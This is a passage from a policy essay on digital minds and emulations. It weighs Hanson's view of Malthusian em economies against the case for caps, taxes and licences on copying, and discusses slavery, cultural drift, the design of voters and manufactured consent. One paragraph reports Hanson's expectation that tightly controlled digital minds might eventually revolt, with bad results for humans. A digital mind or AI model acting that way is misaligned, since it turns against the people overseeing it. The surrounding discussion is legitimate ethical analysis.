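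Emulations would also avoid much of what makes human poverty hard. In the *Superintelligence 18* discussion, Hanson said they would work long hours to survive but need not feel pain, hunger or cold, and that their surroundings would look luxurious to us. He advises people to study their descendants' lives before disowning them, as they should with a child who had disappointed them. We would give the same advice to the foragers who criticised farmers and the farmers who criticised industrial society.

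One reader replied that the luxury would last only as long as it didn't distract anyone from work, because minds indifferent to it would do better in the labour market. Hanson agreed that the surroundings couldn't be too distracting but thought they could still be luxurious.

Caplan was not reassured either. In Econlib (2016), he responded to Hanson's observation that most humans and nearly all animals have lived near subsistence. He wrote that if middle-class American parents learned that their child would earn a subsistence wage, hearing this observation would make them feel worse. In Econlib (2009), he had been more relaxed about Hanson's forecasts. He thought our descendants would care more about having children than we do, and that any who wanted a different life could afford one. Descendants with property may be able to, but a copy whose wage equals her running cost can't afford anything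 else.

The disagreement is partly about values. *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection* calls this difference fundamental because the world of *The Age of Em* would contain very little of what we value, yet Hanson doesn't consider it undesirable. Caplan adds in *Robin Hanson's The Age of Em* that Hanson's analysis tacitly assumes emulations are just as human as we are. If they turned out not to be conscious, their lives would contain no joy to offset the work.

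Hanson predicted in 1994 that selection would favour uploads who value life even when it is hard or short. If lenders fund only emulations who are glad to exist on very little, their gladness is weak evidence that their lives are good, so asking them would not settle the question. Hanson could answer that evolution also selected humans for wanting to live, so our own testimony has the same flaw. It does to some degree, but nobody chose our ancestors from a million applicants specifically because they said they were glad to exist.

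### Taxes, delays and separation

Hanson expected voters to demand action against uploads. He argued that politicians should tax uploads and copies instead of forbidding them, and give the money to people who would otherwise lose out. Total wealth would grow more slowly than without the tax, but faster than without uploads. He admitted that governments often fail to identify the losers. He noted in a footnote that, counted per copy, the tax would take money from the poor and give it to the relatively rich.

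He thought delay would make the transition more unequal. While politicians held uploading back, computers would keep getting cheaper, so the first few dozen uploads could multiply into billions and fill almost every kind of job before others had a chance. The change would also be more sudden, which could lead to war or unrest.

Hanson also warned against keeping uploads apart from other people. He noted that short people could in theory revolt and kill all the tall people, but they don't, partly because "some of their best friends are tall people". Violence is more common between groups that live separately. He wanted uploads to live among ordinary humans and use the same financial institutions, and he warned against taxing them especially heavily or treating them as property.

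Much of this is compatible with limits on copying. A tax on copies is itself a limit, and a cap on copies doesn't have to delay the first upload or separate uploads from anyone. A cap could also reduce the inequality Hanson feared. If each person could have at most 1,000 copies, filling a million lawyers' jobs would take about 1,000 different originals.

But his argument about delay does count against a cap that may later collapse. Suppose a cap on the number of minds holds for 20 years while the world's computing capacity doubles every 1.6 years, as Restrepo's figures suggest it recently did. Capacity would then be nearly 6,000 times what it was at the start. If the cap failed, owners could switch those machines to running minds almost immediately. A cap that rose steadily on a published schedule would make a sudden jump smaller, but it would also give up some of the protection the cap was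 meant to provide.

### Slavery and cultural drift

Hanson makes a harsher charge in the blog post that welcomes Malthusian competition among digital minds. He says that keeping such minds servile and preventing their culture from departing from ours, as some people want to do, looks a lot like slavery. We teach our biological descendants when they are young, he argues, but then let each generation change its culture as it likes. His main concern is whether digital minds may develop their own culture, not whether they are paid little.

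Hanson's *Cultural Drift Of Digital Minds* explains why he thinks control would also harm everyone else. A society's norms and status markers are hard to vary among people who live together, so they improve mainly when whole cultures compete and the less successful ones disappear. The world now has less cultural variety, weaker selection among cultures and faster change within them than it did a few centuries ago, so Hanson thinks norms are drifting away from what lets a society survive. He sees falling fertility as one result, and expects a shrinking population to stop innovation after a little more than half a century's worth of progress at earlier rates.

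Digital minds could replace the missing people. If they could also copy themselves freely, wages would fall to subsistence, and cultures with bad norms could succumb to poverty, disease or war, as they did in the past. But minds under strict human control might not be able to form separate cultures. In that case, Hanson expects the culture they share with humans to keep drifting until the minds revolt, which might end badly for humans.

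A defender of limits can answer the charge of slavery by saying that limits can restrict the creation of new minds without anyone owning existing ones. Under a bond or a quota, a digital lawyer could still quit her job, keep her wages and found a new religion. She would need permission only to start another mind. Unlimited copying would not rule out slavery, since a firm that owned one mind could run a million copies of it. This reply is weaker for a tax on particular values, or for inspectors who can read minds to find hidden copies, because both could prevent digital minds from forming the culture they want.

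Limits also don't have to shrink the population or stop selection among cultures. In the earlier example of tradable permits, fast copiers grew from 1 per cent of the population to half in about 69 years, although the total never grew by more than 1 per cent a year. Hanson could object that this is too slow and that real selection requires failing cultures to suffer. His argument is strongest against a steward whose limits are meant to weaken selection. The evolution he calls healthy produces cultures that survive and spread, but Bostrom feared that evolution could gradually eliminate every kind of being we care about while still producing complex, intelligent organisation.

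*Considerations on Cultural Drift* suggests that people could protect particular values without restoring selection. Hanson expects future societies to discard truth-seeking, which he holds sacred, as innovation falls and Malthusian pressures return. According to the post, this is doubtful because truth-seeking is useful, and those who want to preserve it could build something like monasteries. If Malthusian pressure would eliminate truth-seeking among humans, it might also do so among digital minds, so Hanson's own remedy might not preserve it. He could reply that a fast-growing digital economy would reward discoveries more than a stagnant human one, but this gives no assurance that values without economic benefit would survive.

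### Choosing the next electorate

A state that licenses new minds also has power over its future electorate. Suppose a state has a million voters, and 45 per cent of them support the governing coalition. Each year the state licenses 30,000 new citizens, and the coalition makes sure that 80 per cent of them are supporters. The coalition starts 100,000 votes behind and gains 18,000 a year, so it has a majority in the sixth year without having to persuade any existing voters or falsify any ballots.

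Officials with power over reproduction have abused it before. In the twentieth century, American states sterilised more than 60,000 people under eugenic laws, often because officials considered them unfit to be parents. A licensing office for digital minds could go further, since it could choose in detail what kind of person each new mind would be.

Mistakes would be especially hard to correct under a singleton, because it would have no neighbours to learn from. A cap that was too low would also be hard to recognise as a mistake, because the people it harmed most, if never existing can harm someone, would not be there to object. Bostrom suggested that a good singleton could deliberately maintain different societies within itself. If those societies set different limits on copying, people could at least compare the results.

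Shulman and Bostrom ask whether this power could acceptably be used to design new minds that reliably support certain rights and privileges for humans. They defend the outcome by comparing it to the protection that societies already give to minorities with expensive needs, including the elderly, the disabled, white rhinos and the British Royal Family. They are more concerned that the method itself may be wrong. Many people would object to parents who genetically engineered a child to have particular loyalties, because this would bypass the child's own will.

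Bostrom and Shulman see two differences in the digital case. Programmers may have no natural default to leave alone, since they have to give a mind some preferences, and they may be able to add respect for humans without causing inner conflict. The first point shows only that someone must choose, not that every reason for choosing is acceptable, and wanting a voter who will keep you in power is a bad reason. Bostrom and Shulman also advise against making many permanent choices early, particularly ones that could remove the will to reverse them. Designing an electorate to love the existing rules would be such a choice.

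Abolishing the licensing office, however, would transfer this power to whoever had the most hardware and the strongest wish to make copies. A firm or a party could then design voters on a far larger scale than the coalition could, with no published quota to limit it.

### Consent made to order

Without limits, someone could also make minds that consent to being miserable. A participant in the *Superintelligence 18* discussion argued that it would be easy to find people who agree to be copied with hardly any assurances about what happens to the copies. An egoist who doesn't identify with his copies might not care. Once wages were low enough, minds facing starvation might consent to extensive experiments on themselves in return for a promise not to be left in abject pain. Hanson saw no need for employers to seek out people willing to give up everything, since workers near subsistence have little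 left to give. Such workers do have little money to give up, but they could still agree to pain or fear.

Even if only one person in a million would accept a miserable life, that is about 8,000 people out of eight billion, and an employer needs to scan only one of them. The employer could also train a mind to approve of whatever he planned to do to it.

Consent protects workers today because an employer has to satisfy people whose wishes he didn't choose. It protects them much less if he can choose their wishes before he creates them. Bostrom and Shulman therefore advise against making minds that will probably suffer, even if those minds would be glad to have been made. The risk of a copy suffering is a stronger reason for regulation than the risk to other lawyers' wages, because no later payment can undo her suffering.

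Limiting copying requires a licence, and the danger of a licence depends on how much choice it gives officials. A driving examiner has little control over who drives, because anyone who passes a published test gets a licence. A bond with a published price works in much the same way. A quota that officials distribute as they please gives them almost complete control over who comes into existence. A lottery would remove that control, and an auction would pass much of it to the rich.

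A rule against creating miserable minds would be hard to apply because there is no accepted way to measure how much a digital mind suffers. Inspectors would have to use their judgement, and a biased inspector could reject a whole kind of mind by claiming that its life would be bad. To reduce this risk, the law could let inspectors refuse a mind only on evidence of likely misery and require them to give reasons that the applicant could challenge in court. Inspectors would still make mistakes, but a wrongful refusal is easier to correct than a wrongful approval, because the maker can store the design and start the mind years later, while suffering that has already happened can't be undone.
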